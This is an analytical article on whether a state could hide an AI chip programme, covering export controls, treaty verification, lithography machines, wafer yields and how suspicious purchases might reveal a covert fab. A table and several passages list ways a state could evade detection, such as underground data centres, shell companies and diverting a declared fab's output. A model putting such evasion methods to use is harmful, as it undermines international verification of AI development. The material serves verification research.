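# Can a secret AI chip programme be hidden? The hardware supply chain as a means of detection

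## The argument that a secret chip programme is hard to hide

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised processors called AI chips. Developers buy these chips by the tens of thousands, and very few factories can make them. Governments already restrict trade in them, and researchers have proposed treaties that would cap the computing power used to train a model. Many analysts think that a state or company could not get around such limits by assembling the hardware in secret, because the purchases, construction and hiring would reveal the project.

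### Chips, fabs and export controls

An AI chip does the calculations needed to train and run AI models. The best-known example is the H100, designed by the American company Nvidia. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end chips meant for data centres, which excludes the processors in phones and home computers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

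A fab is a factory that makes chips by building circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A finished wafer is cut into many dies, each of them one chip. In an AI chip, the processor sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print very fine circuit patterns on the wafer. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds these machines. A production step that depends on very few suppliers and can't be quickly replaced is called a chokepoint.

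An export control forbids the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers unless the government grants a licence. Until November 2026 American rules required licences for advanced AI chips going to about 40 countries. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), they also required licences for buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, Macau or another restricted country. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the American government suspects that chips are being diverted, and covers data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

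A serious AI project needs many chips for training, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. One chip would take far too long, so developers link thousands and split the work among them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, though the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. The larger naval reactors could supply that much, but it is far more than an ordinary office building could handle.

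### What a project may hide, and where its hardware comes from

A covert project can conceal its existence, its scale or its purpose. A secret fab conceals its existence, while a known fab that makes more chips than it reports conceals only its scale. The owner of a known data centre, with its chips counted and registered, can conceal its purpose by training a forbidden model while claiming to serve customers. These categories can overlap. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, raises the possibility of inspecting every aluminium smelter in case a state has converted one into a secret data centre. Outsiders would know about the building and its heavy electricity use but would be wrong about what happens inside.

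This matters a good deal for a country with a large, open chip industry, because it needs to hide only where some of its fabs' output goes, not that it owns the fabs.

A secret project can get its hardware in three ways: by keeping back chips it already owns, diverting chips others made, or making its own in secret.

Keeping chips back takes the least effort. Barnett expects that states may stockpile chips if they see a prohibition coming, and may refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, which would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

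Diversion means moving a lawfully made chip to a user or place that the rules do not permit. Today, this takes the form of smuggling past export controls. Under a treaty, chips could also disappear from a declared data centre, from a storeroom or in transit. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker suggests a check borrowed from earlier work on chip inspections. The inspector picks serial identifiers at random and asks the operator to produce those chips.

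Baker distinguishes several methods of secret production. A state can declare all its chip-making machines but under-report what they produce, run undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or build a secret fab. Under-reporting uses wafers and chemicals but requires no new machines or hidden building, whereas a secret fab requires all of these.

The supply-chain argument is much stronger against some projects than others. A state that secretly keeps chips it already owns buys nothing new, so the only purchases to find are years old. To find them, the draft treaty provides for collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Its drafters assume that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten agree, and they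 expect the search for hidden existing chips to be the first part of a treaty to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Even if the argument against secret fabs is sound, a hidden project could therefore still have plenty of hardware.

### Denying an input and revealing a buyer

A state can use a supply-chain hub in two ways, which arguments about secret chip programmes often conflate. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes both in global networks where a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. It can also use the hub to learn who deals with whom, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell.

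A country that can watch a network cannot always exclude others from it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies at the hubs to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they shut other countries out.

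Chip inputs vary in the same way. Banning ASML from selling EUV machines to a country denies it the machines but may reveal nothing, because a buyer who expects a refusal won't place an order. The remaining signs would be attempts to buy a machine through a front company or to build a substitute at home. An input with many sellers cannot be withheld for long, but an unusual quantity in customs records may still draw attention. Some inputs may be useful for neither denial nor detection. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the raw materials of chip-making are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

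Blocking a country's chip imports can even make a secret programme harder to detect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists local chip manufacture as a way to evade analysis of customs data, and a country that cannot import chips has a strong reason to make its own.

The distinction also changes what evidence can prove. If only a handful of firms can make advanced chips, a programme outside those firms will fail whether or not it is secret. The difficulty of the engineering shows that a project would be slow, small or impossible, but not that anyone would notice it.

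### The argument in five premises

Scher and Thiergart make this claim briefly in a report dated November 2024 and posted to arXiv in June 2025. In an appendix table, beside an entry on general intelligence gathering, they write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international regulations with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. They give no detailed analysis, describe the table's feasibility ratings as quick, preliminary estimates, and leave the details of tracking chip production to future work. Their main text adds that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and that tracking critical components such as EUV machines would likely make it feasible to prevent covert production for years. Koopmanschap and Barten reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, arguing in a single sentence that the complexity and size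 of a frontier fab make covert construction infeasible. That sentence combines two arguments, since complexity is a reason to expect denial and size is a reason to expect revelation.

Spelled out, the reasoning needs five premises:

1. The project needs many advanced AI chips.
2. Those chips need rare inputs, which few suppliers can provide.
3. Getting the inputs leaves signatures, that is, observable traces such as an order, a building, a heat source or a group of recruits.
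4. Someone is in a position to see the signatures and to interpret them.
5. Detection comes early enough to stop the project, or the prospect of it deters the project from starting.

The argument depends on all five premises, which are less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If, for illustration, each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%.

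Whether a project needs many chips depends first on how fast training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at the lowest rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. At the highest rate it would take three, so the number of chips needed is very uncertain. Efficiency gains also help rich developers, so a project that aims to match the current leaders, rather than just reach a fixed level of capability, may still need an enormous number. Distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, needs roughly as many chips in total but removes the conspicuous central site. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and they think a state would readily pay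 30% more for this. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes.

The rarity of an input depends on the number of suppliers and the quality of the substitutes. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation or finer, and Samsung held the rest. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory. But Sastry and colleagues also note an argument that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, at a significant loss of efficiency. How large that loss is, and how long a country would need to develop its own machines, are engineering questions with partly known answers. Even a machine that is scarce on the world market may be easy to get for a project that can take one from a fab in its own country.

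Signatures have to be distinctive as well as present. Wasil and colleagues go through five ways in which one state could look for another's undeclared data centres without its permission, and they pair each with a way to escape it:

| Method | What it might pick up | A possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial imaging | Cooling equipment, waste heat | Building underground, pumping heat into a large body of water |
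| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff, contractors or neighbours | Strict secrecy, a very small organisation |
| Energy monitoring | Heavy electricity use | Masking the load, placing the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | A surge in imports of chips or parts | Making chips locally, using older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments to chip suppliers | Shell companies |

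Recruitment could also expose a secret programme. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication, so others might notice if many of them left their jobs to join it.

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. If each of five traces had an independent 20% chance of catching someone's attention, the probability that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But independence is a strong assumption, because one well-run front company can deceive the supplier, the bank and the customs office together. Evidence on whether weak signals add up in this way would come from records of real purchases, and above all from the base rate, the share of similar purchases, buildings or power loads that belong to innocent users.

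Someone must also observe the traces that a project leaves. Suppliers see orders, customs officers see shipments and banks see payments, but each sees only a part. Under Farrell and Newman's conditions, a government must have jurisdiction over the firm that holds the record and the legal means to demand it. If the project buys from a supplier in its own country, foreign governments may never see the record. Observers must also interpret what they see. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, the load of about 10,000 H100s. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power on that scale, so the size of the load does not identify an AI project. Past cases can show whether intelligence agencies understood the purchases they saw. Some current rules push the task onto sellers. The American rule of November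 2026 applies when an exporter has "knowledge" that chips are going to a data centre that serves restricted customers at scale, and Legal 500 expects that exporters will have to examine their customers more closely as a result.

The last requirement is timing. Wasil and colleagues ask that a violation be very likely to be discovered, and before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. The relevant evidence is when a project placed its first orders, when outsiders first suspected it, and when it had working hardware. For AI, a late discovery may achieve little because, as Barnett points out, once a model exists other states may have no way to verify that its owner has deleted every copy, so seizing the chips would not undo the training.

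Deterrence depends on what the leaders of a possible project expect, which is harder to observe. A moderate chance of exposure may deter a government that fears the consequences, but one that expects no punishment may go ahead even if it knows that others will find out. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to a violation out of their analysis, and Barnett treats weak deterrence and enforcement as a separate danger from failure to track the hardware.

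## The machines needed to make an advanced chip

The rare inputs that AI chips are said to depend on are mostly machines. A fab for advanced chips holds hundreds of machines of many types. Some types are made by a single company, while others are used in ordinary chip factories all over the world. How hard it is to produce chips in secret depends on which machines the producer needs and how many.

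### From a design to a finished chip

Production begins with electronic design automation software, which turns engineers' description of a circuit into a physical layout. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA supply most of this software. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) puts the design time for a leading AI chip at a year or longer. Designers fit the layout to a specific manufacturing process, using rules and data supplied by the fab, so a secret fab couldn't simply print a stolen Nvidia layout meant for TSMC's process. But people can copy software and do design work in any office, so this stage leaves few traces.

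Each printing step uses a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that step. Mask makers write the patterns with electron beams, and the most advanced writing machines come from IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan. AGC and Hoya make most of the blank plates for EUV masks. The same set of masks can print ten wafers or many thousands, so an order for masks may show that someone is making a chip but is little help in estimating how many.

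The fab then builds the chip on the wafer in layers. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists the steps for one layer. A machine deposits a thin film of material, and another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the photoresist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, reactive gases etch away the material that the photoresist leaves exposed, and a beam of charged atoms may then alter the electrical properties of the silicon. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist and starts the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

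Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in deposition and etching. Tokyo Electron also makes nearly all the machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV lithography. The American firm KLA leads in inspection, which finds defects before the fab does more work on a bad wafer. Grunewald and Phenicie reported in 2023 that the Chinese suppliers Naura and AMEC had made substantial advances in deposition, etching and cleaning machines.

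Lithography is the most concentrated market. ASML had about 83% of worldwide lithography machine sales in 2025. Canon and Nikon compete with it in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method. China reportedly has a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine.

TSMC, Samsung and Intel are among the few companies that can run all this machinery at the leading edge. The Chinese foundry SMIC brought a 7 nm-class process to volume production in 2023, five years after TSMC. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, it used foreign-made machines.

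An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes from different fabs. Memory makers etch vertical channels through their dies, fill them with metal and stack the dies so that the channels connect. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate this market. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and its memory side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries signals between them. TSMC does this for the H100 using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Ordinary packaging is much more widespread. According to industry figures from 2021, China had 22% of the world's assembly, test and packaging plants, but Taiwanese companies dominated advanced packaging.

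### Inside an EUV machine

A standard formula gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the width of the feature and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process, and for regular lines printed in one exposure it can't fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.27, they print lines about 38 nm wide. A standard EUV machine has a smaller NA of 0.33, but its 13.5 nm light lets it print lines about 13 nm wide.

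That light is hard to make. Inside the light source, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. A carbon dioxide laser strikes each droplet and turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma gives off light at 13.5 nm, which a curved mirror collects and directs into the rest of the machine. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber slows flying tin that would otherwise coat the mirror.

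Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works under vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company in which ASML owns a 24.9% stake, makes the mirrors. Each has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, spaced so that the faint reflections from each layer reinforce one another, but still loses about 30% of the light. Four mirrors shape the beam, the mask reflects it, and six more mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer. After these 11 reflections, about 2% of the light is left (0.7¹¹).

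Researchers in Japan produced the first EUV images in 1986, and ASML began studying the method in 1997. Its 2006 prototype took 23 hours to process one wafer. Machines ready for commercial production arrived only in the late 2010s, and the latest standard model processes 230 wafers an hour. This history is good evidence that denying a country access to ASML's machines would hold it back, since it would face a long programme to develop its own.

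### Buying and running one in secret

ASML sells few EUV machines, and each is expensive. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), the company sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. It planned to make about 65 of the standard type in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. Customers expected demand for their own chips to exceed supply through at least 2028, and some already wanted to order machines for 2030. A machine that went to a secret buyer would leave a gap in ASML's deliveries while its known customers were waiting. To hide the sale, people in manufacturing, finance and shipping would all have to falsify records, and the Dutch government would have to miss or permit an unlicensed export.

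The machine weighs almost 200 tons. By a widely repeated account, one shipment fills 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo aircraft. Freight companies and customs officers would handle parts of it, although they may not recognise what is in a crate with false papers. Specialists then have to reassemble and align the machine at the fab. For some customers, ASML also does the final testing there, so its staff must know where the machine is and whether it works.

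Servicing the machine is harder to hide than delivering it, because servicing continues for as long as the machine runs. The mirror that collects light from the plasma can lose about 10% of its reflectivity in two weeks, and fabs replace it roughly once a year. ASML keeps engineers near its customers to deal with faults around the clock. It trains them itself, because people with the right skills are scarce and can't usually be hired from other industries. A hidden operator would need a steady supply of replacement parts and trained engineers, or the machine might soon stop working.

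Electricity use is a weaker clue. An EUV model that ASML measured in 2020 drew about 1.3 megawatts, ten times as much as an immersion DUV machine. That is only about a hundredth of what 100,000 H100 chips draw, and it would not stand out at a large industrial site.

These obstacles apply only to a machine at an undeclared site. At a declared fab, service engineers may visit every day and still not know who will receive the chips.

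### Reaching 7 nm without EUV

A label such as "7 nm" refers to a generation of manufacturing and no longer matches any dimension on the chip. The closest wires on TSMC's first 7 nm chips are about 40 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. A single immersion exposure can't print them, because the narrowest lines and gaps it can print are 38 nm each, which puts the centres of the lines 76 nm apart.

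Fabs get around this limit by making one layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. They can divide the pattern between two or more masks, print and etch one part, coat the wafer again and print the next part in the gaps. Each pass has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Alternatively, a fab can print widely spaced strips, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the strips. Two thin walls remain for each strip, doubling the number of lines. Repeating the process doubles it again, though the fab needs further masks to cut the lines to shape.

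TSMC started volume production at 7 nm in 2018 with DUV alone. It used this process to make the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020. EUV is therefore a chokepoint only for the newest generations of AI chips, and a country with enough immersion DUV machines can make older but useful ones without it.

Using DUV machines instead of EUV takes more work. ASML, which sells both, reports that a single EUV exposure replaces several DUV exposures, with fewer masks and process steps and a better yield (the share of dies that work). In 2020 an immersion DUV machine could process about 296 wafers an hour, compared with 136 for the EUV model of the time. If a layer needed four DUV exposures, the immersion machine could complete it on only 74 wafers an hour. Each exposure also requires time on coating, developing and etching machines.

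Small losses add up over many steps. If multiple patterning adds 100 steps to a process and each step ruins 0.5% of the dies, only about 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰) survive the added steps.

The older method's one advantage for a covert project is that it uses less electricity. In 2020, an immersion DUV machine used about 0.45 kilowatt-hours per exposed wafer, and an EUV machine used 9.64. Four DUV exposures would therefore use less than a fifth as much electricity as one EUV exposure, though the additional etching and deposition would offset some of the saving.

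### How many wafers a hidden stock needs

The H100's processor is a very large die, with an area of about 814 mm². Engineers often estimate the number of dies on a round wafer with this formula:

N ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by S, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer the result is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 complete dies. If half of them work, a wafer yields 31.5 processors, and 100,000 processors need about 3,200 wafers.

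The table shows the total at different yields and compares it with a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month, a plausible size for a commercial plant.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 processors | Share of the fab's yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50.4 | 2,000 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 31.5 | 3,200 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 12.6 | 7,900 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 6.3 | 15,900 | 4.4% |

An inexperienced producer is more likely to end up in the lower rows if its dies are large. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the chance that a die has none is e^(−AD), where A is its area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of 1 cm² has an 82% chance of having no defects, while a die the size of the H100's has a 20% chance. Designers can recover some imperfect dies by switching off the faulty parts, so actual yields may be higher.

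A fab's yield also depends on experience. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reports that Samsung's first 3 nm process began with a yield of 10–20%, and TSMC's with 60–80%. Fabs improve their yields by running many wafers and tracing the causes of failure. A secret fab that runs only a few thousand wafers may never learn enough to do this.

The lithography itself wouldn't take long. If each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures, a single machine could print all the EUV layers on 3,200 wafers in about seven weeks. This assumes 1,000 exposures a day, roughly what EUV machines achieved in practice between 2019 and 2022.

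Without EUV, the project would need more silicon. An A100 does the 16-bit arithmetic used in training at about a third of the speed of an H100, so matching 100,000 H100s would take about 320,000 A100-class chips. A wafer holds 62 of these dies, which are slightly larger than the H100's. The project would need about 10,300 wafers at 50% yield, or about 25,800 at 20%. If each wafer needed 60 immersion exposures, one machine running at 6,000 exposures a day could print all 25,800 in under nine months.

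Memory would use more wafers than the processors. If each H100 has five memory stacks of eight dies each, 100,000 chips need 4 million memory dies. If each die covers 110 mm², about 579 fit on a wafer, so the project needs some 6,900 memory wafers even if every die works. A government that controls a processor fab but no suitable memory fab would still have to buy, stockpile or divert the memory.

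These quantities would be easy to hide in the output of a large declared industry, but a secret fab producing so little would not be proportionally easier to equip. An output of 3,200 wafers a year is about 270 a month, around a hundredth of what the commercial fab in the example produces. Each wafer still has to go through the same hundreds of steps, so the secret fab needs nearly every type of machine, though it could manage with one or two of each where a commercial fab has dozens. If a machine breaks and there is no spare, production stops.

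According to Grunewald and Phenicie, a full-size modern fab takes about three years, $10 billion and 6,000 construction workers to build. A small fab would need less of each, but its cost would not fall in proportion to its output. A state that already has a suitable fab would find it far easier to divert 1% of that fab's wafers than to build another.

### Which machines would stand out

Buying a machine that is essential for making AI chips may reveal nothing about the buyer, because the machine may also have other uses. The table below shows who makes each main type of machine and who else wants it.

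| Machine | Main makers | Ordinary buyers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | A few makers of advanced processors and memory |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Many processor and memory fabs |
| Older DUV lithography | ASML, Canon, Nikon | Fabs of almost every kind |
| Advanced mask writing | IMS Nanofabrication, NuFlare | Mask makers that serve leading fabs |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Naura, AMEC | Fabs of almost every kind |
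| Inspection | KLA, ASML, Applied Materials | Most fabs, with the finest tools at advanced ones |
| Memory stacking and advanced packaging | Hanmi, ASMPT, Besi and others | Memory makers, packaging plants |

So few companies buy EUV machines that an order from an unfamiliar buyer would attract attention at once. An order does not show that the buyer plans to make AI chips, however, because manufacturers also use EUV to make phone processors and ordinary memory. An established buyer could order another machine without raising questions about its purpose.

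Immersion DUV machines are a harder case because the same machine can make 7 nm-class AI chips or much less advanced ones for cars and phones. ASML sold 45 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and hundreds more are already in fabs. They need an export licence to leave the European Union, so the authorities know the buyer and the stated use. But the sales record doesn't show the masks or the rest of the process, which determine what kind of chip the machine makes.

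Orders for deposition and etching machines are the most likely to come from innocent buyers. ASML expects the world's chip industry to add capacity for 780,000 wafers a month in each year from 2025 to 2030, which equals 26 new fabs a year of 30,000 wafers a month each. A secret fab that needs only one or two of each machine would account for a very small share of the machines ordered. A supplier might become suspicious of a customer who ordered the most precise etching, inspection and mask-writing tools together, but customers would normally order these from different companies.

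### Used machines and spare parts

About 95% of the lithography machines that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and many fabs sell the ones they no longer need. ASML itself sold 27 used lithography machines in 2025 and 38 in 2024 (ASML, 2026). These figures exclude sales between other owners, in which the original manufacturer may not take part.

Most second-hand machines are too old to print the finest layers of an AI chip. But even an advanced chip has many layers with coarser patterns, so a covert project could buy old machines for those layers and save its scarce immersion or EUV machines for the rest. Used immersion machines would weaken the chokepoint far more, since the calculation above suggests that one or two might be enough to produce a stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

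Owners can also increase the output of the machines they already have. ASML's *Financial performance* attributes a 26.2% rise in service and upgrade sales in 2025 partly to upgrades of EUV machines and heavier use of equipment. The next standard EUV model will process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. Tom's Hardware calculates that this adds 21,600 exposures a month without taking up more floor space. ASML also sells upgrade packages for older machines. After an upgrade, an inspector who only counts machines would underestimate what a fab can produce.

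Some of this work is done without the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* mentions reports that Chinese owners have upgraded older DUV machines through unofficial sellers. ASML warns investors that customers may do more of their own servicing or turn to other suppliers. A determined owner who is refused new DUV machines or parts therefore still has other options for years.

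Old machines become harder to maintain. ASML has spent about ten years redesigning electronic parts for the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s, because suppliers had stopped making the originals and experienced engineers were retiring. The company hopes to keep the machines running until at least 2035. A secret operator would have to solve similar problems with fewer people and without the original drawings.

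Buying second-hand helps much less with EUV, because all the commercial machines are fairly recent and the few companies that own them have little reason to sell while they are waiting for more. Some of the main components have only one supplier. An operator who lost access to ASML could dismantle one EUV machine to repair another, but would have fewer machines after each serious fault.

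## What purchases of materials and parts can reveal

A fab buys a lithography machine once, but it has to buy photoresist, gases and replacement parts for as long as it runs. Each order gives outsiders another chance to notice the fab. But hospitals, solar-panel makers and ordinary chip factories buy many of the same goods, so an observer has to work out which buyers might be hiding a chip programme.

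### How much a suspicious order proves

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for this problem. It combines the base rate, here the share of all buyers who are covert, with the reliability of a warning sign:

P(covert | sign) = P(sign | covert) × P(covert) / P(sign)

Suppose that 1 buyer in 1,000 is covert, and that a warning sign, such as an order from a company with no known factory, appears for 90% of covert buyers and 5% of innocent ones. Among 100,000 buyers, 90 of the 100 covert buyers and 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent ones would show the sign. The probability that a buyer showing the sign is covert is therefore 90 / (90 + 4,995), or about 1.8%. An agency that followed up every case would investigate about 55 innocent companies for each covert one.

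Further signs quickly raise the probability that a buyer is covert, provided the signs are independent. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.05, which is 18. The odds start at 1 to 999, so two signs bring the probability to about 24% and three bring it to about 85%. However, only 73% of covert buyers (0.9³) will show all three signs, so waiting for all three would miss the other 27%. The result also depends heavily on the starting assumption. If 1 buyer in 10,000 is covert, rather than 1 in 1,000, three signs bring the probability to only 37%.

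Real signs are rarely independent, because one innocent event often produces several of them. A start-up equipping its first fab will order photoresist, process gases and vacuum pumps within a few months, from an address that no supplier has heard of. If 40% of the innocent buyers who show the first sign also show the other two, about 2,000 innocent buyers in 100,000 will show all three, alongside 73 covert ones. The probability that a buyer showing all three signs is covert then drops from 85% to about 3.5%.

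A sign with very few false alarms is stronger evidence than three ordinary ones. A sign that appears for 90% of covert buyers but only 1 in 10,000 innocent buyers raises the probability that a buyer is covert to 90% by itself. How much a purchase reveals therefore depends mainly on how many innocent customers buy the same thing, and much less on how badly the fab needs it.

### Goods that only EUV fabs buy

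By this standard, the most revealing goods are those that work only with EUV light. The collector mirror, which needs replacing about once a year, is the clearest example, because a hidden fab could get one only through ASML.

EUV mask blanks also have few buyers, namely the chipmakers that make their own EUV masks and a handful of specialist mask makers. A chip with 15 EUV layers needs 15 finished masks, so a project might buy a few dozen blanks to allow for spares and rejects. An unfamiliar customer would stand out, but masks last so long that the project may place only one order.

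EUV photoresist comes almost exclusively from a few Japanese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. The leading three are Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical. If each coat takes 2 to 5 millilitres, a project that prints 15 EUV layers on 3,200 wafers uses only about 100 to 240 litres a year.

The supplier learns a lot about whoever buys those litres. Chemists have to reformulate the resist for each new manufacturing process, and Tom's Hardware reports that this takes hundreds of rounds of testing between supplier and fab. JSR used to send samples to Taiwan from Japan, the United States and Belgium, and lost weeks to shipping in every round. In April 2026, after a request from its customer TSMC, JSR set up a joint venture to build a plant in Taiwan, which may open in 2028. A secret fab that developed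 its own EUV process would need a similar partner, and the partner's staff would know roughly what the fab could make. Photoresist also usually spoils within about a year, so the fab would have to keep ordering it.

Even these goods have some innocent buyers, such as research institutes that test new resists. Purchases by a declared EUV fab are also no sign of a secret programme, because the fab would buy all of these goods anyway.

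### Photoresist for older machines

A project that used immersion DUV machines would need none of the EUV goods. It would instead need ArF photoresist, which is named after the argon fluoride laser that provides the machines' light. The project described earlier, with 25,800 wafers and 60 exposures on each, would use roughly 3,000 to 8,000 litres of this photoresist, or 3 to 8 tonnes.

Japanese firms dominate this market too. Liberty Times' *反制中國稀土武器 日本有王牌？*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, puts Japan's share of advanced photoresist at about 90% and describes China as almost wholly dependent on Japan for the ArF type. But ArF photoresist has many innocent buyers, including every fab that makes chips between about 65 and 7 nm for cars, phones and much else. These fabs order it routinely, so an order would be a useful lead only if it came from a company with no known fab.

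Public trade figures reveal little about such purchases. For example, in late June 2026, posts on Chinese social media claimed that the four main Japanese photoresist suppliers had stopped taking orders from China. yam News' *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), a commentary, checked the claim against Chinese customs data. China had imported 21,100 tonnes of photoresist from Japan between January and May, slightly more than in the same months of 2025.

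Those figures can't settle the question, because they end before the supposed halt and a single tariff code covers resist of every grade. The commentary claims that new ArF orders had fallen almost to zero and that cheaper grades made up the weight, but its analysis relies on a Chinese finance blog. Outsiders also disagreed about whether Japan had changed its rules. yam News describes a new licensing procedure for ArF and EUV resist from November 2025, with reviews of up to 90 days. Liberty Times reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, knew of no change like the one described in the press.

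China imports about 50,000 tonnes a year under this code, based on those five months. The hidden project's 3 to 8 tonnes would be less than one part in 6,000 of that.

### Wafers, quartz, gases and vacuum parts

Every fab needs blank wafers. Five companies make most of the 300 mm ones: Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists silicon wafers and EUV machines among the inputs that governments could restrict. Restricting wafers might work because so few firms sell them, but wafer orders are poor evidence of a hidden AI project. A commercial fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month uses 3,200 in about three days, and the blanks for AI chips look like the blanks for camera sensors.

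High-purity quartz is one step further back in the supply chain, because wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles. Two companies that mine at Spruce Pine in North Carolina supply most of the purest natural quartz. A single silicon crystal gives well over a thousand wafers, so a small project would need only a few crucibles, far fewer than solar-panel makers use. A project that bought finished wafers would need quartz only for furnace tubes and wafer holders, which every fab replaces regularly.

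Neon makes up most of the gas in a DUV machine's laser. Large orders suggest lithography, but they could come from old fabs as well as new ones, and display factories and eye clinics also use lasers of this kind. A small project might not place large orders, because it would have only one or a few lasers to fill. Ukraine was a leading supplier of purified neon until Russia invaded in 2022. EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reports that the resulting shortage led South Korea to look for other suppliers and start production at home. An observer therefore has to watch more suppliers now.

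Fabs also need dozens of other gases and chemicals, and several were in dispute or short supply in 2026. One is dichlorosilane, which is used to deposit thin films on wafers. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that, from 8 September, Chinese companies importing it from Japan had to pay customs deposits of up to 99.2% while China investigated whether Japanese firms were selling it too cheaply. *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) describes how those curbs affected another group of chip materials. South Korea gets 90% of its imported bromine, which fabs use in etching, from Israel. Both advanced and ordinary chips require all of these materials, so buying them doesn't show which kind the buyer is making.

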